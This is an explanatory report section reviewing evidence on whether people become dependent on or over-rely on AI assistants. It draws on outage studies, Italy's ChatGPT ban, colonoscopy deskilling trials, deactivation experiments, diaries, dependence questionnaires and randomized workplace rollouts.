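The best-known evidence from outages suggests that workers had learned from their assistant. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a US software company. About a third of them received a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that suggested replies they could send, edit or ignore. The tool raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average.

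The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it with a load test, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The researchers compared chats during major outages with chats from before the agents had the tool. They measured how long each chat took, because they had no data on whether individual chats solved the customer's problem.

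When the tool was working, chats were 10–15% shorter than before adoption, and this improvement appeared immediately. During outages, agents who had used the tool for one month were hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were faster. This gain during outages came from agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely in their first month. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages than before adoption. Learning would produce this pattern, whereas dependence should have made the heaviest users slower when the tool failed.

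The size of the effect is less credible than its direction. Chats during outages were 15–25% shorter than before adoption, a bigger improvement than when the tool was working. Taken literally, this would mean that experienced users did better without the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest instead that customers may have brought different problems during outages, but that could also explain some of the apparent learning. Outages also didn't affect every agent, so some of these chats may still have included suggestions.

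Shorter chats aren't necessarily better, either. With the tool, the most skilled agents resolved slightly fewer of their chats and had slightly less satisfied customers, yet they followed its suggestions increasingly often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that they relied on it too much. The outage analysis doesn't report these agents' results separately, so an average gain could hide a loss among the best workers.

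The outage analysis compares agents with their own earlier chats and with colleagues who had not yet received the tool, after adjusting for the calendar month and length of service. It excludes agents who never received the tool, although NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, states that agents in an outage outperformed those who had never used it. Colleagues who had not yet received the tool are probably a fairer comparison. Before they had it, agents who later received the tool resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never did. A simple comparison with the weaker group would therefore have exaggerated how much agents learned from the tool.

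The study is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread dependence in this job after a few months. It may not apply to assistants that do more of the work. The customer service agents read each suggestion, decided whether to send it and saw how the customer reacted, so they had many chances to learn. A programmer who delegates a whole task to a coding agent may never see the steps.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

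Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned on April 28. Two research teams studied how the ban affected programmers on GitHub, which hosts software projects and publicly records contributions to open ones. The teams reached opposite conclusions about inexperienced programmers.

Both teams used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose Italian programmers averaged 6.0 contributions a week before the ban and 5.7 during it, while programmers in similar countries went from 5.4 to 5.5. Then

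effect of the ban = (5.7 − 6.0) − (5.5 − 5.4) = −0.4

Italian output fell by only 0.3, but it would presumably have risen by 0.1 without the ban, as it did elsewhere. The method removes permanent differences between countries and any changes that affected all of them equally. It assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the ban. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before the ban.

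The studies are Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 4 working days before the ban and 4 after it began | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
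| Main measure | whether a user produced anything on a given day | number of contributions per week |
| "Inexperienced" users | newer half of accounts | newest quarter of accounts |
| Effect on all users | no clear change | down 6.4% |
| Effect on inexperienced users | up 8–9% | down 15.2% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that, during the ban, project owners accepted a larger share of the code changes that inexperienced users proposed, though this gain peaked after two days and then shrank. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code that took time to detect and fix. In a study they cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. If this explanation is right, the ban protected inexperienced programmers from overreliance. But the data don't show how anyone used ChatGPT, and Kreitmeir and Raschky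 accept that ChatGPT may just have distracted them.

Bonabi and colleagues estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The shorter window therefore doesn't seem to explain the conflict, although Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain it either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted contributions. The studies also differ in their comparison countries, definitions of inexperience and baseline periods, any of which could matter.

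The longer study has an uneven baseline. Relative to the other countries, Italian output was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it. Those differences could be due to chance, but they are as large as the ban's estimated effect. Using only the last four weeks before the ban as the baseline, a rough average of the weekly figures gives a drop of about 4%. The effect also varied from week to week, with clear or borderline falls in the first and fourth weeks and little change in between.

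Users who switched to other tools also make the average loss look smaller. If half of all users found an equally good replacement, a 12% loss among the rest would appear as an average loss of 6%. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that programmers in Italy could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot was still available.

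To test whether people switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in supported languages and 8.5% in the others. Because the two figures are statistically similar, they conclude that few people switched. But output did fall less in supported languages, as it would if people had switched, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule switching out.

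People could also get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN by then, and got similar results. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor rose suddenly within days of the ban.

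Neither team knew which programmers used ChatGPT, so the ban's average effect also includes those who had never used it and lost nothing. If a third of the programmers had been using it, a 6.4% average fall would mean a fall of about 19% among those users.

Even a perfect estimate of the ban's effect could not separate dependence from lost help, because programmers in the comparison countries still had ChatGPT. The estimate corresponds to the whole 30-point drop in the earlier example, with no group that never had ChatGPT to show how much of the drop is dependence. Beginners may have lost the most output only because ChatGPT had helped them the most. Dependence probably explains little of the loss, since ChatGPT had been public for only four months and few people would have had time to lose skills they already had.

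Bonabi and colleagues report that beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. The remaining shortfall might suggest a longer-lasting problem, but it was not statistically significant. Their finding on learning, an 8.4% fall in the use of new programming languages during the ban, was only borderline significant.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

Researchers can measure skill more directly in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the live video. This software is much simpler than a conversational assistant, but clinics record what the doctor finds in each patient, so researchers can compare detection rates with and without the software.

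*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Because neither set used AI, the comparison tests whether unaided performance declined, separately from the immediate effect of losing the software's help.

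*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the full results:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. They had expected experience to protect the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. The researchers suggest in Scientific American that continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused.

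The study was observational and had no group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with a heavier workload may be more tired or have less time for each patient.

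The patients may also have differed. If doctors tended to use AI for those most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance alone. A centre that happens to see many patients with adenomas in one three-month period will usually see fewer in the next.

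A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

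| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they performed the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the software to mark growths might fade once the software is gone. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not lost a skill, so the effect would not count as dependence, which is defined as a lasting state. The effect would still matter for patients in any clinic that uses AI for only some procedures.

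The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, but the 95% interval runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. In Poland the odds fell by 31%, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). The software didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

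The results for the inexperienced Norwegians are even harder to interpret, because they were still learning. On average, their colonoscopies after AI took place 17 months later than those before it. If ordinary practice would have raised their rate to 40% in that time, a rate of 36.3% would be a sign of dependence, even though it is higher than their starting rate. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which adds to the uncertainty.

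To resolve this, researchers need doctors at the same stage of their careers who never used AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, had such a group. They report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later practice than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so a difference in talent between two or three people could have produced the result.

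### Paying people to give up AI

Researchers can also randomly assign people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment so far on general-purpose assistants. The researchers recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day group served as the control. Having its members give up AI too made the two groups' experience of the study more alike.

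A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. Those who complied received $80 for two weeks or $5.71 for one day. Of the people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the control group had complied fully. The extension couldn't detect the use of chatbots other than ChatGPT on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it.

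Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, giving it up affected their social lives. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
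| Social support | +0.10 (p = 0.02) |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 (p = 0.02) |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 (p = 0.08) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (p = 0.58) |

These effects are small. A change of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The average difference in socializing time was not statistically significant, although it grew over the two weeks. Mood and general psychological well-being did not change measurably.

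Participants' written answers give some idea of what replaced the assistant. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 42% described improvements, 42% reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions. About 19% had sought more contact with others. Only 8% explicitly described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

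The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can displace human contact even for people who don't use it for company, but weaker evidence about how this happens. Some participants turned to other people instead, but the question was about social life, so the answers don't show what happened to most of the tasks they had used the assistant for. They may have done them alone, used a search engine, postponed them or dropped them. Participants can record such choices in diaries as they make them, as in a Korean study of people who went without their assistants.

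Weaknesses in the design could also affect the social results. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for this. They also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who would have found it hardest.

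The experiment didn't test how well participants worked, so it is unclear whether they had lost any skills. The two groups worked for similar amounts of time, but people without AI may have produced less in that time. Two weeks after the study, the two-week group felt more competent than the control group, but that doesn't show whether their skills had changed.

A performance test would have helped, but that alone could not have identified dependence. Everyone in the experiment was already a regular user, and the control group went back to AI after a day. Like the Italian ban, the experiment lets us compare people who have the assistant with people who have lost it. Zhao and colleagues note that as the number of non-users shrinks, it becomes harder to study AI by giving it to people for the first time. It also becomes harder to find people who can show what users' skills would have been without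 AI.

### Complaints during outages

When a popular chatbot goes down, many users complain on social media, and some write that they cannot work without it. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024. It describes frustration, anxiety, jokes and ways of coping, and treats them as signs of both emotional and practical dependence.

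Complaints like these are poor evidence of dependence. People also complain when their email fails, because they have lost something useful. In the earlier example, a worker whose output falls from 100 to 70 has good reason to be annoyed, whether people who never had the assistant produce 80 or 60. Some posts are jokes or exaggerations, and users who calmly switch to another tool have little reason to post.

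The number of complaints about an outage is also a poor measure of how much users depend on the assistant. If 5,000 people complain about an outage that affects 10 million, nobody knows how the other 99.95% managed. A longer outage, or one during working hours, would also produce more complaints even if users were no more dependent. The complaints are more useful for finding out which tasks people could not complete, so that researchers can test those tasks.

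A developer's own records of an outage could support a much better study. Some failures affect the users of one server but not another, and if the developer assigns users to servers more or less at random, then which users lost the assistant is also more or less random. The developer could compare the two groups' work during the outage and over the following days to see whether the affected users caught up. This would work best for products that also record the finished work, such as coding tools. To separate dependence from lost help, the developer would still need to know how well similar people who have never used an assistant perform.

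## What do diaries and surveys add to the logs?

Outage records can show that a user stopped working, but not whether they then did the task by hand, asked a colleague or left it for the next day. To find that out, researchers have to ask the user. In a diary study, people report what they do or feel soon after it happens, over several days or weeks. In a survey, they answer questions once, about a longer period. Either method can help establish what users did after they left the product and what they think they would have done without it, two facts that deployment data usually lack. People can't report errors they never noticed, so neither method supplies the ground truth.

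### How diary studies work

Diary studies differ in what prompts an entry. In an event-triggered diary, people write whenever a specified event happens, such as an urge to open a chatbot. In experience sampling, people answer questions when prompted, usually by a phone, at set or random times. Random prompts give a fair picture of the whole day but miss short events. Someone who uses an assistant 20 times in an eight-hour working day, for three minutes each time, spends an eighth of the day on it, so five random prompts would find them using it less than once a day on average.

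Event-triggered diaries capture more of these moments, but only the ones people notice. A programmer who approves a command by reflex is unlikely to stop and write about it, so these diaries tend to miss the least attentive use.

Diary entries also interrupt people's work. People skip entries when they are busy, which may be when they check the assistant's output least. Keeping a diary can change behaviour too, because recording whether they checked each answer reminds people to check. Researchers can estimate this effect by asking a randomly chosen group for entries much less often and comparing the two groups' telemetry.

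### Four days without a language model

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined a diary with a break from language models. Ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, gave up the tools for four consecutive working days. Participants mostly relied on willpower, but those who struggled could install a browser extension that blocked the services.

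Whenever participants felt the urge to use a language model, they opened a web page and answered seven questions. These covered the prompt they had wanted to enter, how difficult the task was, how stressed they felt, and how they would manage without one. They answered eight more questions at the end of each day, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards for about an hour.

Some participants postponed work, dropped it or accepted a lower standard. A computer science student put tasks off until the study ended, and a biology student gave up organizing information that ChatGPT would normally have organized. The computer science student also decided that emails to a professor, which ChatGPT usually revised, didn't need perfect English. An English teacher was nervous to discover how much longer it took to find materials, and had to rearrange the schedule or work overtime.

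Participants did the rest themselves or asked other people. They found web searches laborious because they had to work out the right keywords again. They worried about bothering colleagues with questions, though two found human help more useful than a language model's. Several also found that working alone helped them understand their work better and feel that it was their own, whereas with a language model they had tended to accept the output without working through each step.

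The most useful result for measuring overreliance is about which tasks people thought they should have done themselves. Some participants realized they had been delegating tasks at the core of their profession, while a computer science student concluded that learning to write code unaided was not worthwhile for a career in research. A log would record both as delegation, and only the users can say whether they regret it.

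Oh and colleagues attribute dependence to the workplace as well as the person. They describe language models as infrastructure, meaning that people plan their work assuming the tool will be there. One student's professor had told them to use a language model to get paperwork over with. Another participant had once considered using one cheating but now thought that people who abstained only hurt themselves. Oh and colleagues therefore argue that the difficulties during the four days reflect adaptation to a technology rather than personal failings or lost skill.

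That explanation fits the unpolished emails and the overtime, which are examples of lost help. It doesn't fit as well for the junior developer who said they couldn't "even catch a bug" after habitually copying code without understanding it. The diary may also have missed the most dependent behaviour. The biology student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT, and would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

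A study of ten people can show that a reaction occurs, but not how common it is. If one in ten heavy users reacts in a certain way, a random sample of ten would include no such user 35% of the time. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose people who used language models often, scored high on a dependence questionnaire, and were willing to stop for four days. All ten reported that the models had held back their skills, which is less surprising in a group chosen this way.

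The number of diary entries is a poor measure of how often people felt the urge. Participants had to write at least five entries a day, and the total of 200 is exactly that minimum for ten people over four days. Four of the participants normally used language models more than 20 times a day, so the count probably reflects the quota.

### What dependence questionnaires measure

Oh and colleagues selected their participants with half of the LLM-D12, a 12-statement questionnaire introduced in *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025). People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six statements measure "instrumental dependency", or reliance on the model for tasks and decisions, and the other six measure "relationship dependency", or treating it as a companion. The averages below come from the original British study and from *Developing and Validating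 the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026).

| Statement | Type | UK average | Spain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | Instrumental | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | Instrumental | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" | Instrumental | 2.8 | 2.1 |
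| "I share details about my private life with it" | Relationship | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | Relationship | 2.9 | 2.6 |

To develop the scale, Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote 26 statements based on their own theory of dependency, tried them on 27 people, and then surveyed 526 people in the UK. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people answer in similar ways. They identified the two groups using half of the sample and confirmed them with the other half.

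Tran and colleagues found the same two groups among 386 people in Spain, but the evidence was mixed. RMSEA, which measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, was 0.10, and when planning the study they had given 0.08 as an example of a poor fit. They argue that RMSEA can make the fit of small models look worse than it is, and two of their other measures were acceptable.

The answers were also consistent with one another. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, which for k statements with an average correlation of r is approximately

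alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Tran and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the six instrumental statements, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between statements. This is good, but a high alpha is easier to get when several statements have almost the same meaning, as two in the table do. Consistent answers show that the statements measure something in common, which may not be dependence.

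Both studies compared the scores with other questionnaires, on subjects such as trust in the model and internet addiction, and with people's own reports of their use, but not with logged behaviour. In the UK, self-reported frequency, device, location and use of voice or text together explained 16% of the variation in instrumental scores. The scale therefore measures more than heavy use, but nobody has tested whether high scorers catch fewer errors or perform worse without the assistant.

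Yankouskaya and colleagues define instrumental dependency as a form of overreliance, but none of the scale's 12 statements is about whether the user checks the output. Someone who consults a model about every decision and checks its answers carefully could score as high as someone who accepts everything it produces. The scale is better suited to finding people for a study, as in Korea, than to measuring overreliance.

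Another questionnaire, the 18-item LLM Dependence Scale, separates functional dependence (tasks and decisions) from existential dependence (identity, emotions and companionship). According to Tran and colleagues, it covers losing the ability to solve problems independently and feeling discomfort when the model is unavailable. These questions come closer to measuring dependence as a lasting state, but people may misjudge what they could do alone.

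Behavioural evidence is scarce well beyond these two scales. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all relied on surveys, and only one scored behaviour that researchers had observed. The studies often defined one problem but measured another, so two results about "AI dependence" may describe different problems.

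The wording of a questionnaire can even produce higher scores for people who rely more on AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 US undergraduates and sorted them into four types. About 34% were "strategic" users, who used AI deliberately and evaluated its output critically, and 4.5% were "dependent". The strategic users scored lowest on writing outcomes.

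Hossain attributes this to questions of the form "I use AI to achieve X", which give low scores to people who achieve X without AI. The explanation is plausible, but the outcomes were self-reported, so the study can't show whether the strategic users wrote better. A developer who asked users how much the assistant helps them would face the same problem, because the most dependent users might give the best ratings.

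### The dispute over addiction

Several questionnaires adapt their questions from addiction research. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, adapts the criteria for gaming disorder and covers preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance and loss of control. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales modelled on substance-use disorders and argue that it is too early to call chatbot use addictive. In their view, that would require convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, which research on chatbots has not provided. They warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

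The criteria borrowed from addiction can mislead when applied to ordinary work. If a programmer uses an assistant more each month, plans the day around it and gets frustrated when it fails, this could count as tolerance, preoccupation and withdrawal, but so could the same behavior with email. The criteria that distinguish addiction are harm and failed attempts to stop. Most people in the deactivation experiment did stop for two weeks, which is some evidence against widespread loss of control, although only people willing to try could take part.

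The developers of the LLM-D12 also reject a clinical approach, because people may have good reasons to use a model for efficiency or support. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) explains that the scale can't diagnose addiction because it leaves out relapse and total loss of control. The paper still suggests that high scores may be a precursor to addiction. Testing that would require following the same people over time.

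Dagnino and colleagues found that addiction-like use consistently goes together with depression, loneliness and social anxiety. But most of the studies questioned people only once, so it is unclear whether lonely people turned to chatbots or chatbots made people lonelier.

Reports from software workers contain little that resembles addiction. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 of them. Most described using language models routinely because they were efficient, while a smaller number had trouble limiting their use or felt emotionally attached. The researchers also saw signs of overreliance in people who consulted a model before documentation or colleagues, but these people still verified its output, and consulting a model first isn't overreliance in itself.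 The survey aimed to describe experiences rather than count them, so it can't show how common any of these patterns is.

### Where perceptions and records differ

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared telemetry with developers' opinions. The researchers worked with JetBrains, which makes programming software, and used records from 800 developers over the two years ending in October 2024. Half had used the company's AI assistant at least once a month since April 2024, and half had never used it. The researchers separately surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI tools. The last two columns show the average monthly change in each count.

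| Survey question | Increased | Decreased | Count in the logs | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% | 3% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48% | 10% | Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |
| Editing own code | 44% | 6% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using outside code | 37% | 19% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching context | 26% | 21% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

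After two years, the average AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters and making about 2,300 more deletions a month than at the start. Yet half of the survey respondents thought AI had not changed how often they edited their code. JetBrains' *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) concludes that developers are largely unaware of how their work has changed.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The survey and the logs covered different developers, so the study can't show that any developer misjudged their own behaviour. Only about 5% of invited developers were included in the analysis. Among those who noticed a change in editing, about 27 reported an increase, which matches the logs, and 4 reported a decrease.

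The survey questions and the log counts also measure different things. A developer who types more will normally delete more, without feeling that they revise their code more often. The clearest mismatch is in context switching. Survey opinions were almost evenly split, while the logs showed a rise among AI users and a fall among non-users. But the survey asked about switching between tasks or thoughts, and a developer can return to the editor many times while working on one task.

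METR's study is better evidence of misperception because it compared developers' estimates with their own recorded times. The developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The study also cannot show that the assistant caused the changes. Sergeyuk and colleagues note that AI users were more active in general and may have had different jobs or motivation. Some "non-users" may have used a competing coding tool or ChatGPT in a browser.

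The interviews provide evidence of checking that the counts can miss. One developer reported triple-checking AI-written code and still feeling uneasy about it. Such a developer's logs might show no extra debugging sessions, because reading code closely leaves no debugging record. A flat trend in debugging is therefore consistent with developers checking the code carefully or not checking it at all.

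### Questions triggered by the logs

A product could combine logs and surveys by asking users a short question after a particular logged event. Sergeyuk and colleagues similarly propose showing developers how their own editing and reuse of code changes, so that they can avoid overreliance. A question would go further by collecting information that telemetry can't record.

Suppose a writing tool detects that a user has inserted a large block of the assistant's text. An hour later, when the user has had time to check it, the tool asks three questions:

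- Did you check this text, and if so, how? (Read it closely, opened a source, asked someone, or did not check.)
- How serious would a mistake in it be?
- What would you have done without the assistant?

The first answer records checking done outside the product. The second gives the user's estimate of the loss, which is needed to apply the checking rule. The third question is similar to the Korean diary's question about how people would manage without a language model, and its answer gives a rough idea of what the assistant replaced.

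The tool should choose events at random and include some small insertions for comparison with the large ones. If it asks about some types of event more often than others, the analysis has to correct for that. Suppose users make 500 large insertions and 9,500 small ones, and the tool asks about 20% of the large ones and 1% of the small ones. If everyone answers, and users left 60% of the large and 20% of the small insertions unchecked, about 41% of the answers will be "did not check". The true share is 22%, because small insertions are much more common than large ones.

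Missing answers are harder to correct for. If the tool asks 200 users whether they checked and 60 reply, 45 of whom say they did, the apparent rate of checking is 75%. The true rate could be from about 23%, if none of the 140 who didn't reply checked, to 93%, if all of them did. Researchers can narrow this range by using the logs to compare how much people who ignored the question edited their text with how much those who answered did.

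A company with many users can ask each of them very little. As with planted errors, about 1,000 answers are enough, so if 30% of users reply, the company needs to ask about 3,300 users once each. The Korean diary, by contrast, required at least 43 answers a day from every participant. Some users will say they checked the assistant's answer when they didn't. If the product records clicks on sources, the company can compare some of these claims with the log.

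The answers would give the share of outputs that users say they check, not the catch rate, which is the share of errors they correct. To see whether the two are related, the company could ask the same questions about outputs it later discovers to be wrong, for example after a malfunction. If users who reported checking had corrected 60% of the errors and the others 10%, the answers would be a useful substitute for the catch rate. If both groups had corrected 30%, either the reports were unreliable or the checks didn't work.

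## What can a randomized rollout establish?

In a randomized rollout, chance decides who gets an assistant or feature, or who gets it first, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The comparison group shows what would have happened without the assistant or feature, which users can only guess and deployments usually don't reveal. Randomization doesn't show which outputs were wrong, so a rollout that records only speed can't measure overreliance.

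### What a company can leave to chance

| What chance decides | Example | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Half of the staff get a licence | The effect of being offered the assistant |
| Timing | Half get it in January and half in July | The effect of having it for up to six months |
| Encouragement | Everyone can use it, but half get a reminder or a lesson | The effect of the encouragement and of the extra use it causes |
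| A single feature | Everyone uses it, but half see sources beside each answer | The effect of that feature |

Randomized timing is the easiest to defend to staff, since everyone gets the assistant eventually. But from July the company has no non-users left, so it can only compare people who have had the assistant longer with people who got it later. If dependence develops within a few months and then levels off, a test a year later would show no difference between the groups even though both had become dependent.

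Randomly encouraging some people to use a chatbot works when anyone can already open it. Trials that vary a feature also work when everyone has the assistant. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a programming course in Taiwan where every student had the same AI tutor. Some got a personalized sequence of problems, and others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. A trial like this tests something the developer can easily change, but it can't show whether the tutor itself does harm.

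### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Some people ignore an offer, and others find the tool without one. Researchers therefore report two estimates. The effect of being offered the tool, also called the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, regardless of who used it. The effect of using the tool is

effect of use = effect of offer ÷ (share who use it with the offer − share who use it without)

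Suppose an offer raises use from 20% to 70% and lowers scores on a later unassisted test by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect of use is then −0.10 ÷ (0.70 − 0.20), or −0.20. The division works because the offer changes the behaviour of only half the people:

| | Share of people | Effect of the offer on their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool anyway | 20% | 0 |
| Use it only if offered | 50% | −0.20 |
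| Don't use it either way | 30% | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.10 |

The −0.20 figure is an average for people who used the tool only because of the offer. It doesn't cover the 20% who would have used it anyway, who may include the most dependent users.

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- Chance decided who got the offer, and the groups stayed comparable until the final test.
- The offer changed how many people used the tool.
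- The offer affected scores only by changing use.
- Nobody used the tool less because of the offer.
- One person's offer didn't affect another person's use or score.

The third is often doubtful. Suppose a teacher who receives an AI tutor also prepares less for class, and this alone lowers every student's score by 0.04. The true effect of use would then be (−0.10 + 0.04) ÷ 0.5, or −0.12, instead of −0.20. The error is larger when the offer raises use by less. If the offer had raised use by only 10 percentage points, the teacher's behaviour alone would look like an effect of −0.40 on the students who used the tutor.

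### Why time and output are not enough

Most workplace rollouts measure time or output, because software records both automatically. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave randomly chosen staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarizes emails and meetings and drafts text inside Microsoft's office software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's telemetry to follow 7,137 workers for six months, half of whom had access. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.

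The offer reduced the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For those who became regular users because of the offer (using Copilot in at least half of the weeks), the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the original average. Time in meetings did not change measurably. Workers finished co-written documents sooner, but not documents they wrote alone.

The estimated savings of 1.3 hours a week from the offer and 3.6 hours from regular use imply that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. But over 90% of workers with a licence used Copilot at least once, and the 3.6-hour estimate attributes any time saved by occasional users to the regular ones. If half of the licensed workers had become occasional users who saved 30 minutes a week each, the regular users would have saved about 2.9 hours instead of 3.6. The estimate for the offer avoids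 this problem because it doesn't depend on how the savings are divided between regular and occasional users.

Neither estimate can reveal overreliance, because Dillon and colleagues had no access to the content of the work. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email threads as other workers, in less time. Copilot's summaries may have been accurate and saved them unnecessary reading, or may have omitted deadlines that workers would have noticed in the original emails. Either would reduce the time spent on email.

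Overreliance can even make a trial's result look better. Suppose a worker saves 78 minutes a week, 20 of them by no longer checking summaries, and a colleague then spends 30 minutes on email repairing the mistakes. The firm gains 48 minutes overall. The trial would record a gain of 78 minutes if the colleague was outside the study, and a difference of 108 minutes between the two workers if the colleague was in the control group.

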